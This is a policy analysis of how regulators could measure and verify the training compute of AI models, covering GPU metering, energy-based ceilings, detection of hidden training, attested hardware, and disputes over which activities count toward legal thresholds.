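Pedersen and colleagues work for Nvidia, which makes both the chips and the monitoring software, but they published detailed tests of the method. They first ran 3,500 matrix multiplications for which they knew the exact number of operations. For most combinations of chip and number format, the metered utilisation was wrong by one to two percentage points on average. It was usually too high because the chip pads matrices with zeros to fit its block sizes, and the counter includes the extra arithmetic. After they corrected for the padding, at least 95% of the estimates were within two points for every combination.

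Real training jobs are a harder test because nobody knows the true number of operations. For the 608 jobs on H100s, Pedersen and colleagues compared metered utilisation with the figure from the training software, which calculates operations from the model's design, much like the architecture-based estimate. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the figures for individual jobs often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.53.

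Part of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job, which trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilisation, while the meter showed 26%. The model compressed its data before passing it to the experts, the parts of the network that each process some of the tokens. The software counted operations as if the data were still full size, which roughly tripled the count. After Pedersen and colleagues excluded 82 jobs affected by this mistake or a similar one, the correlation rose to 0.78.

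These cases are good evidence for metering. The hardware counters do not use the developer's calculation of the work, so they avoid the circularity that can affect the developer's two estimates. But when Pedersen and colleagues corrected the software's calculation for the 288-GPU job, the result fell to 18%, which was 28% below the meter's figure. An unexplained gap of that size would use up nearly all of the Commission's margin.

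The two methods agreed more closely on large jobs. For groups of jobs on 768 GPUs or more, the average difference was between 2% and 12% of the software's figure. Developers of large models with well-understood designs may therefore gain little accuracy from a meter. The benefit is greatest for new designs, where the formulas are most likely to be out of date.

Metered and declared figures can also differ when neither is wrong. On one job with 256 GB200s, the software gave a utilisation of 26% and the meter 34%. The chips had repeated some calculations to save memory, and the software had not counted the repeats. Including them raised its figure to 33%. A meter counts every operation the tensor cores perform, and the operator has to subtract any that the law excludes.

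### Shared chips, large logs and private data centres

Erben and colleagues found no way to meter utilisation separately for each process when several share a GPU. They expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs, because it complicates memory management. Partitioning partly solves the problem, since some Nvidia GPUs can be split into as many as seven partitions and DCGM provides readings for each one. Power readings are less helpful, because AMD's partitioned chips have a single sensor and report its reading only for the main partition.

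The size of the logs depends heavily on the sampling interval. Erben and colleagues consider the logs unwieldy in clusters of 100,000 GPUs. If storage grew in proportion to the number of machines, the Princeton monitor, which takes a reading every 100 milliseconds, would produce about 37 terabytes a day on such a cluster. With a reading every 30 seconds, it would produce about 125 gigabytes a day, which is easily manageable. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a commercial service that already gathers regular DCGM readings from customers' machines.

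A regulator could accept just the averages that Erben and colleagues suggest, while the operator kept the detailed logs for inspection. An inspector could then check the averages against the logs. The retention period would be important, because a regulator may not question a figure until long after training has finished.

Another objection is confidentiality. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical readings could expose details of a customer's data. They propose that cloud providers hold the records and state in their terms of service what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. The provider could then give the regulator only a total. Customers already trust providers with their code and data, so a log of chip activity seems a modest addition.

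This solution works less well for the companies that matter most, because many leading AI developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with the cloud companies that supply them. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to these developers, so that a company could not avoid them by classifying its computing as internal. The company would then be metering itself. Its figures would probably be more accurate than an estimate based on assumed utilisation, but it could alter the readings before anyone else saw them.

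### A public archive of readings

Almost all the detailed evidence on metered figures in large training runs comes from companies that have no duty to publish it. A 2026 proposal calls for publicly funded computing centres to publish their GPU readings in a shared archive, labelled with what each machine was doing at the time. Researchers could use the archive to develop common standards and to learn how reliably such readings distinguish training from other work. Public projects that train open models can supply both large enough runs and the labels, whereas leading AI companies are unlikely to label their runs for outsiders and independent researchers lack the machines.

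The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, on which researchers trained the open language model Apertus. Alps already has much of the equipment needed for metering. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) describes a tool for the cluster that collects DCGM readings, including multiprocessor and tensor-core activity, and plots them over time. Apertus's parameters and training data are public, so anyone could calculate 6 × P × D for the model and compare it with the metered total. This comparison would be a useful test of both methods outside Nvidia.

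The idea comes from satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in 2019, the public had no independent way to follow the outage. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers to monitor the satellites, which was possible because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the EU publishes the signal format. GPU readings, however, stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them, so the archive would depend on operators volunteering their data. According to the proposal itself, these would be the operators nobody is worried about, and AI companies might offer voluntary participation as a substitute for real verification.

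## The case for checks that do not rely on the operator

A company that trains models in its own data centre controls both its declared and its metered figures, and can falsify software readings as well as estimates. It may have a reason to, since a developer whose total is just below 10²⁵ FLOP avoids the EU AI Act's heavier duties. On this view, neither figure is sufficient evidence of how much compute the company used.

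Supporters of independent checks want evidence that the operator cannot alter, and current law does not provide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Much of the research on such checks concerns treaties, under which rival states would need to inspect each other's AI development. A government that hides a training run has far more resources than a company that misreports to a regulator. A method that fails against a state might therefore still be good enough for domestic law.

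### The compute balance

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector accounts for compute by working out how much a data centre could have supplied and subtracting the declared uses that someone has verified. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the operator has to show that the remaining, unexplained compute is too little for a prohibited training run.

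The result depends heavily on whether the inspector counts operations or accelerator-hours. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At the European Commission's peak figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, they could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company declares training runs that total 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspector confirms them. That leaves 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, more than four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Yet the declared runs could have kept every chip busy for the whole 90 days at 39% utilisation, which is normal. An inspector who counts only operations therefore cannot tell a large hidden run from ordinary inefficiency.

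Accelerator-hours give a much tighter result. The same chips supply 21.6 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. If verified uses account for 97% of them, 648,000 remain. Even at peak speed, the chips could perform only 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours, less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

The difficulty is to establish the 97%. A scheduler's log can show that a job held a chip for an hour, but the job may have needed only half of it. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how many hours the declared work should have taken an efficient operator:

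hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation, the declared 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP explain 21.1 million accelerator-hours, or 97.5% of the total. At 50%, they explain only 16.9 million, or 78%. Either assumption could be wrong:

- If the inspector assumes 40% but the company achieves 50%, the company can finish its declared work with 22% of the hours to spare. At the same efficiency, it could perform another 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in secret.
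- If the inspector assumes 50% but an honest company achieves 40%, the company cannot explain 4.2 million of the accelerator-hours that its declared work used.

Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, so that companies cannot gain hidden capacity by working more efficiently than expected. They also suggest that inspectors help honest operators reach that efficiency. Utilisation, the weakest input in a declared estimate, is therefore a weak input in this check too.

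A dishonest company gains by declaring too little training under a compute threshold, but under a balance it also gains by exaggerating its permitted work, because every invented operation can cover a hidden one. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code containing calculations it never performed. Inspectors could search for duplicate jobs and examine the code for unnecessary work, though Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

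The balance applies only to data centres that the inspector knows about. Small remainders also add up, so five data centres that each left 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained would together have enough compute for a run above the EU threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to make such a split easier, so they want governments to track AI chips through the supply chain as well as inspect known data centres.

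Inspectors need not verify every hour in the same way. They could skip chips that a power meter shows were switched off. Scher and Thiergart also propose dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow connections to the outside. Such groups could still answer users' text queries but could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limits might prevent legitimate work with images or video, and they would be less effective if new training methods needed less communication.

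### Energy as a ceiling

Every operation uses energy, so readings from an electricity meter can put an upper bound on how many operations a company could have performed. The inspector can install the meter outside the servers, where the operator's software cannot change its readings.

As an illustration, suppose that a cluster's chips used 10 gigawatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹³ joules. Dividing each chip's peak speed by its rated power gives the number of operations per joule:

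| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit | Assumed power | Operations per joule | Total for 10 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 700 W | 1.41 × 10¹² | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A100 | 312 trillion FLOP/s | 400 W | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The same electricity allows almost twice as much computing on H100s as on A100s. An inspector who does not know the mix has to calculate the ceiling as if every chip were an H100. If the operator has H100s but declares A100s, an inspector who relies on that declaration will set the ceiling 45% too low. An H100's peak speed also doubles in the FP8 number format, which would raise the ceiling to about 10²⁶ FLOP.

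Datasheets do not give a strict ceiling, either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much energy an A100 used for matrix multiplications. In 16-bit formats, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip multiplied. The datasheet values in the table imply 1.28 picojoules. At the lowest measured energy per operation, 10 gigawatt-hours would be enough for 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17% more than the datasheet values imply. At the highest, it would be enough for only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which is useless for training, so the practical limit is probably lower than 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

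This variation gives a dishonest operator room to hide work. Suppose a company declares D operations. The inspector has to accept any energy use that an honest run of D operations might have needed, including the most expensive one. If the company performs the declared work cheaply, it can spend the difference on hidden operations. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit in a formula, written here in simpler notation:

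hidden operations ≤ (D × (e_high − e_low) + S) ÷ e_hidden

The terms e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and e_hidden is the lowest energy use of a hidden one. S covers uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for anything other than calculation. An idle A100, for example, drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

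The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The remaining 58% of the time is enough for hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity, because an A100 performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The energy limit is the same at this point, so the meter adds no further restriction. If the hidden work also uses a 16-bit format, it can reach 0.66 times the capacity. This figure is more relevant to the EU thresholds, which count only floating-point operations.

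Both figures assume that the company could achieve every favourable condition at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed an actual schedule of work that hid at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. With the tightest set of additional checks, which included re-running the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. If these ratios also held for the 10,000 H100s, an energy meter alone could leave room for 5.1 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP in 16-bit formats. The tightest set of checks would leave room for only 4.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold.

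These limits are rough. Kimpson and colleagues could not fix the A100's clock speed, and they read its energy use from the chip's own counter, which they trusted for the experiment. They also assumed that the company performed the work it declared, which a power meter cannot confirm.

### Recognising training from readings

Inspectors may not need to count every operation if they can tell which chips were training models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) draws its evidence from nine basic readings, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which Nvidia's standard software can report once a second.

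Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in all. The runs included training, answering queries with finished models, and other work such as scientific simulation and video rendering. They then built a classifier to recognise training from 30 seconds of readings. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs they had kept out of its training data.

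All the readings were genuine, so the result applies to operators who act in good faith. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline without evasion, but the 1,396 runs behind it must include many of the 421 in which they disguised the training. The classifier was 97.6% accurate in a separate test on kinds of ordinary work it had not seen.

They then spent five rounds devising new disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, even when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. This is encouraging for threshold laws, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. The classifier did much worse when the evader knew how it worked, detecting between 43% and 87% of these attempts if it had not been trained on the particular method.

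Even an accurate classifier can make many mistakes on a large cluster. This one labelled about 3% of the work that was not training as training. If the 10,000 H100s only answered users' queries for 90 days, the classifier would label about 650,000 accelerator-hours as training at that rate, as much as the whole unexplained remainder in the earlier balance. The classifier also does not estimate FLOP, so an inspector who found undeclared training would still have to work out how much compute it used.

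### Measuring from outside the chip

An external sensor can replace readings from the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current to a GPU with a coil around its power cable. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters. A classifier trained on other disguises succeeded only 48% to 88% of the time on the disguise that was hardest to detect, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%.

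Both experiments relied on examples of training, including disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording the current drawn by the declared work and flagging anything different. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a small language model. When he hid 188 episodes of training among the declared work, the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

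One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if each of 10,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. They would have to combine evidence from many chips before they investigated anything.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. In one test, 90 seconds of training among about half an hour of recordings made the monitor miss one type of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no alarms on the declared work, so an inspector would have had no sign of the problem. Kimpson found that giving the monitor known examples of training could reveal some of these failures but not all. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the recording.

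Even with external sensors, some checks still depend on the operator's equipment. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measuring how a chip's timing and memory behave, without relying on the manufacturer's counters or firmware (the low-level software built into a device). Kimpson, Baker and Graham object that such schemes still run on hardware the operator controls.

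### Counters that the operator cannot change

Another solution is to make the chip's own readings trustworthy. Each reading from an attested counter would come with cryptographic evidence of which device produced it and which software that device was running. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their classifier would need against a dishonest operator: a secure way to read the counters, a signed connection to the inspector and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

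Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a more ambitious design in *Part II* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small, separate processor would monitor the accelerator, and a protective enclosure would reveal any physical tampering. The processor could count the operations in a training run across many accelerators and report only the result. Building it into new chips would offer the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

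Mixed clusters would make this harder, because manufacturers would have to modify each type of accelerator. A device that operators could add to existing servers would avoid some of the delay. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. The device might be easier for an intruder to disconnect from the chip than a built-in processor, so its enclosure would be particularly important.

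Adapting the counters already in H100s would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. He argues that devices should be required to show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to break into. This seems reasonable for domestic regulation, because a company that would face penalties for opening a sealed device has a strong reason to leave it alone, even if it has the skill to defeat the seal.

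### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can also repeat some of the declared training. The developer would save the model at intervals, along with the code and data for each section of the run. The inspector would choose some sections, rerun them in a secure data centre and compare the results. This would test whether the declared work was genuine, and software could count the operations during the rerun.

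The inspector can re-run a random sample of sections instead of the whole run. Suppose that 10% of the sections are false and that re-running a false section always exposes it. A sample of 30 sections then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need about 300 sections to reach 95%. Finding large-scale fabrication this way therefore takes little compute, but finding small falsehoods takes more.

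Repeating a section exactly can be difficult even when the developer is honest. Results can vary with the type of chip and with small random differences in how hardware performs the same calculation. The inspector would have to control these differences or allow for them, and might need every type of accelerator used in a mixed cluster. Developers would also have to provide access to their models, code and data, which are some of their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust, and acknowledge that this would be hard to achieve.

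Re-running confirms what the company declared, while sensors can reveal work that it did not declare. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested counters | Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 for widespread use | New or modified hardware throughout the cluster; Petrie and Aarne guess that a 5% increase in cost might be tolerable if regulations required it | Can report totals without revealing the model or data |
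| Off-chip sensors | Laboratory tests on individual GPUs | A few meters for a whole building, or thousands of devices for separate readings from each chip | Needs no access to code, but detailed signals can reveal a model's design |
| Partial re-running | Needs secure facilities and better protection against deceptive code | A trusted cluster, stored copies of the model and computing time for the repeated work | Requires access to the model, code and data, under strict security |

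Building-wide meters are cheap, but they also measure the energy used by cooling, networks and other equipment, so inspectors have to estimate the chips' share. None of the three methods is ready for routine use against a determined operator. Power meters and occasional re-runs could be useful sooner to a regulator that mainly wants to deter misreporting, even if they left some room for hidden work.

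### Evidence that already exists

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, a regulator could start with the provider's billing records, which Ansari rates as usable now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's total FLOP, compare it with billed accelerator-hours and report it twice a year. The reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, or to accredited auditors.

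A check by the provider would expose a customer that left out a large part of its rented computing, although the provider would still need a figure for utilisation. A customer could also divide its work between several providers, so the proposal calls for providers to share information.

Employees are another source, since large AI projects involve hundreds of people, some of whom know how many chips a run used or how long it lasted. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare relevant declarations with what they know and speak privately to inspectors. An engineer who had worked on a three-month run would have good reason to question a declaration of only two months. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they fail if the few people who know about a false figure stay silent.

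### Whether required audits cover compute

AI law is beginning to provide for independent audits, but these may not cover training compute. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which The Paypers describes as audits of safety compliance. That description does not specify whether auditors would have to test the developer's compute total. An auditor could examine whether a company followed its safety procedures and accept its training compute figure without recalculating it.

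Audits that apply only to developers above a compute threshold would also miss any developer that understated its compute enough to fall below it. To catch such a developer, a regulator would need the power to check companies that claimed to be just under the threshold, starting with their chip inventories, cloud invoices and electricity records.

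## The case that what is counted matters more than precision

Even a perfect, tamper-proof meter would only measure how many operations the chips performed. Someone would still have to decide which of them count as training before anyone could tell whether a model had crossed a legal threshold. AI companies also use their chips to generate training data, test models and run experiments that fail, and the people who write counting rules disagree about most of this work. On this view, their disagreement can change a model's total by more than measurement error does, so regulators should settle it before they work on better meters.

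Some supporters of this view would keep compute thresholds but improve the accounting. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project. Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, warns that current rules miss several methods that now make models more capable. Others doubt that any count of operations is a good measure of risk. Cohere, which develops language models, argues this in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

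### Four sets of rules

The EU AI Act counts computation used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by AI models). The European Commission tells developers to generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also lists exceptions, which developers "need not" count but may if they choose.

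Two of the disputed activities involve discarded branches and teacher models. A discarded branch is a version of the model that the developer trains and then abandons. A teacher model is one whose outputs a smaller "student" model learns to imitate, in a process called distillation.

The table compares the Commission's rules with the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre, and Casper and colleagues' proposal.

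| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues (Joint Research Centre study) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | No explicit rule | Include, by implication |
| Synthetic data | Include if private, with rejected samples; leave out if public | No rule | Leave out if reusable; include if it depends on the current state of the model in training | Include, except data that others released openly |
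| Discarded branches | Leave out if they only taught people lessons | Leave out | Leave out | Include |
| Teacher models | Leave out the teacher's training; no explicit rule on running it | No rule | Leave out the teacher's training; include running it for distillation | Include both, unless others released the teacher openly |
| Evaluations | Leave out | No rule | No explicit rule, but the general test implies leaving them out | Include, unless they serve only to reduce risks to society |

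In the Commission's example on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But a developer need not count a failed data-generation experiment whose results it discards. This distinction could be hard to apply. A developer that generated a million samples and kept 1% would have to count the compute for all of them, but if it rejected the whole batch and started again, it could probably leave out the first attempt.

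The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. It does not ask who published the data, so a developer could apparently release its own dataset and stop counting the compute that went into it. To close this gap, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example within six months before work on the model began.

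Erben and colleagues would decide whether to count the compute used to generate data mainly by whether the data would be useful for training another model, and less by who can see it. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would include the self-play because the moves depended on how well the model was playing at the time and would have been much less useful to a different model. They would leave out the compute used to generate a reusable dataset, partly so that a developer that makes its own data is treated like one that buys it. They acknowledge that the AI Act suggests otherwise, because it names synthetic data generation as something to count.

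The gap in the Commission's rules on teacher models could determine whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters processes the same tokens once, at two operations per parameter for each token, that takes another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the teacher's compute raises the student's total to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. The Commission's general rule and its treatment of private synthetic data both suggest that this compute should count, but the guidelines do not say so directly.

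### Recomputation

With recomputation, an accurate meter and a lawful declaration can disagree about a single training run.

As a model processes text during training, each layer produces intermediate results called activations. The software normally keeps them in memory because the backward pass needs them. In a large model, the activations can take up more memory than the chips have. The developer can have the software keep only some of them, for example those at the start of each group of layers, and delete the rest. When the backward pass reaches a group, the software repeats that part of the forward pass to recover what it deleted.

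The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations in the 6 × P × D shortcut, so repeating all of it raises the total by a third, from six to eight. Repeating half of it adds a sixth. In the GB200 job that Pedersen and colleagues metered, the repeated work added about 27%.

Recomputation saves memory but doesn't improve the model. Two developers could train essentially the same model on the same data, and the one whose chips had less memory might perform a third more operations. The Frontier Model Forum leaves recomputation out for this reason, and the Commission does too.

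Casper and colleagues list this exclusion among those they think create loopholes. They want to count the work the hardware actually does, even multiplications by zero. Their argument seems weaker here than for teacher models or discarded branches, because recomputation adds nothing to what the model can do. But counting it would have the practical advantage of bringing the total for a training run closer to the meter reading.

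A tensor-core counter cannot separate the repeated work, because the chip performs the same multiplications both times. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the operator has to multiply the reading by three-quarters to get the legal total. Without this correction, any such run with a legal total between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to be above the EU threshold. But a dishonest developer that had not used recomputation could claim that it had, and reduce a metered total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴. An inspector would have to check the training software's settings to detect the false claim.

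The same problem affects the Commission's hardware formula. The result excludes recomputation if the developer calculates utilisation from the number of tokens processed, but includes it if the developer takes utilisation from the chip's counters. A run with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training plus full recomputation could therefore be reported as 7 × 10²⁴ or 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the lower figure follows the Commission's exclusion of recomputation.

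Erben and colleagues leave open whether recomputation should be counted. They define utilisation by tokens processed, which excludes recomputation, but also write that hardware-based estimates typically capture all computation. If a developer reported both of the figures above, their geometric mean would be 8.1 × 10²⁴, which matches neither way of counting.

### One project, four totals

The following ledger is for an imaginary project, with all figures in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The synthetic data is private and reusable, and the failed experiments contributed to the model only through what its developers learned from them.

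| Activity | Performed by the chips | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Recomputation | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 or 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Evaluations | 1.0 | 0 | 0 or 1.0 | 0 | 0 or 1.0 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
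| **Total** | **15.3** | **9.0** | **7.0 to 10.0** | **7.0 to 9.3** | **14.3 to 15.3** |

The chips performed 1.53 × 10²⁵ operations, but the developer could lawfully declare 9 × 10²⁴ in the EU and stay below the threshold. If it published the synthetic data, its total would fall to 7 × 10²⁴. All the totals in the table come from the same error-free readings, yet the highest is about 2.2 times the lowest, a much larger difference than the 30% error the Commission allows.

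The Forum's figure is a range because the Forum has no rules on synthetic data and evaluations. The Forum sets out to measure training compute, so the lower figure is probably closer to what it intends. Even the upper figure would not cross the EU threshold, which requires more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Only the total under Casper and colleagues' rules is above 10²⁵. The lower end of their range assumes that all the evaluations were tests for dangers to society, which developers could exempt if they justified the exemption in an auditable report. They also admit that basic research is a grey area. Without either the evaluations or the failed experiments, the total would still be 1.13 × 10²⁵.

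This does not mean that the EU should regulate the project. Casper and colleagues did not write their rules for a particular law and take no position on where thresholds should be. A threshold has little meaning until the regulator has decided what to count, and a regulator that adopted their broad definition might reasonably set a higher threshold.

Small exemptions can matter too. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. If developers could also leave these activities out of the total, a project with a full count of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare as little as 9.6 × 10²⁴.

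### The reformers' argument

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. How the rest was treated therefore made little difference. Developers have since moved more of the work into activities that the rules often leave out. For example, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took compute equal to about 25% of its pre-training budget, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

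Distillation can save even more. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI also objects that the Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models can take a lot of compute to build and strongly affect what the final model learns.

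Casper and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how a narrow count can mislead. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure did not include the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues expect developers to move more work into exempt activities if the law rewards it.

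The Commission's rules do seem to offer such a reward. A developer that further trains an existing model must count the compute that went into that model, but a developer that uses it as a teacher for a new model need not. If the existing model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the new one would be above the EU threshold in the first case, however little training was added, and could be well below it in the second.

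Counting the teacher's training in full can put even very small models above the threshold. If a company used one large teacher to train ten small students and added the teacher's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each, even a student that ran on a phone would exceed it. Dividing the teacher's compute between the students would avoid this, but each student's total would then depend on how many others the company made. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of the compute spent on a supporting model improves the final one. They propose including the compute used to run the teacher, which looks like a sensible compromise because the developer can measure it and it belongs to one student.

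Synthetic data is also hard to track, since a developer may use only part of a dataset or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available. They would also add a separate threshold for development costs, so that a developer could not escape regulation just by changing how it obtained its data. Machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot of compute, which a developer could avoid by paying more for data written by people.

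Epoch AI is less confident that a fuller count would solve the problem, because an operation in one stage of training can improve a model much more than an operation in another. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, yet the score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from o1-high's longer reasoning before each answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. It still shows why two models with the same total training compute can differ greatly in ability.

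### Compute and risk

Cohere questions both steps in the reasoning behind compute thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

Because better data and methods can make up for less compute, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, so the two models may differ much less in compute than in size. But the wider point is sound, and Epoch AI's example of reasoning training supports it.

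Cohere's objection about risk would hold even if compute predicted capability perfectly. A model trained on toxic or private data can cause harm even if its training used very little compute. Risk also depends on how people use the model. An error in a summary of a patient's medical notes matters more than one in a search of historical documents. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, even though the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire.

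It also raises the concern that thresholds will draw attention away from smaller models that are already causing harm, and that developers will limit training compute to avoid regulation. Cohere's objection in July 2024 that few existing models were large enough to meet the thresholds is now out of date. A year later, Erben and colleagues thought that the EU's threshold would capture too many models and recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

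Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but accepts compute for now as one of several triggers for testing a model directly. Unlike most measures of capability, compute is available before the model exists. The AI Act also allows for mistakes in both directions, because a developer can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

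A filter based on compute doesn't have to rank models by danger, as long as it catches most of those that need testing. This is a good answer to the objection that compute does not measure risk. Cohere concedes that thresholds have some merit and recommends using other criteria alongside compute. Harm from small models is a reason for additional rules on how people use them, whether or not the largest models have a threshold of their own.

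The reply works less well against the reformers. A filter can tolerate rough numbers, but it fails if the rules leave out the work that made a model capable. A distilled model that falls below the threshold for this reason may get no closer examination unless the Commission notices it some other way. Epoch AI also sees compute as a way to choose models for scrutiny, but warns that it could become a poor guide even for that purpose if the rules cover a shrinking share of what drives capabilities.

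### Labels for meter readings

An operator needs to label meter readings by activity and by model to turn them into a legal total. Much of this is straightforward because data generation, evaluations and failed experiments often run as separate jobs, which the developer can label in the scheduler's log. But recomputation happens inside the training job, so the operator has to calculate it from the software settings.

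Reinforcement learning also mixes activities, because the model generates answers and then learns from them, sometimes on the same chips. The Commission's rules count both activities, so mixing them causes little trouble. Evaluations that run on the same chips in the middle of training are harder to account for, because the rules exclude them and the meter cannot separate them from training. The developer could estimate the operations in each evaluation from the model's size and the number of tokens it processed.

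A developer may not know how to label a job's compute when the job runs. It may abandon a branch weeks later, or publish a private dataset after training has finished. It therefore needs to keep readings for each job, not just a running total, so that it can correct the labels later.

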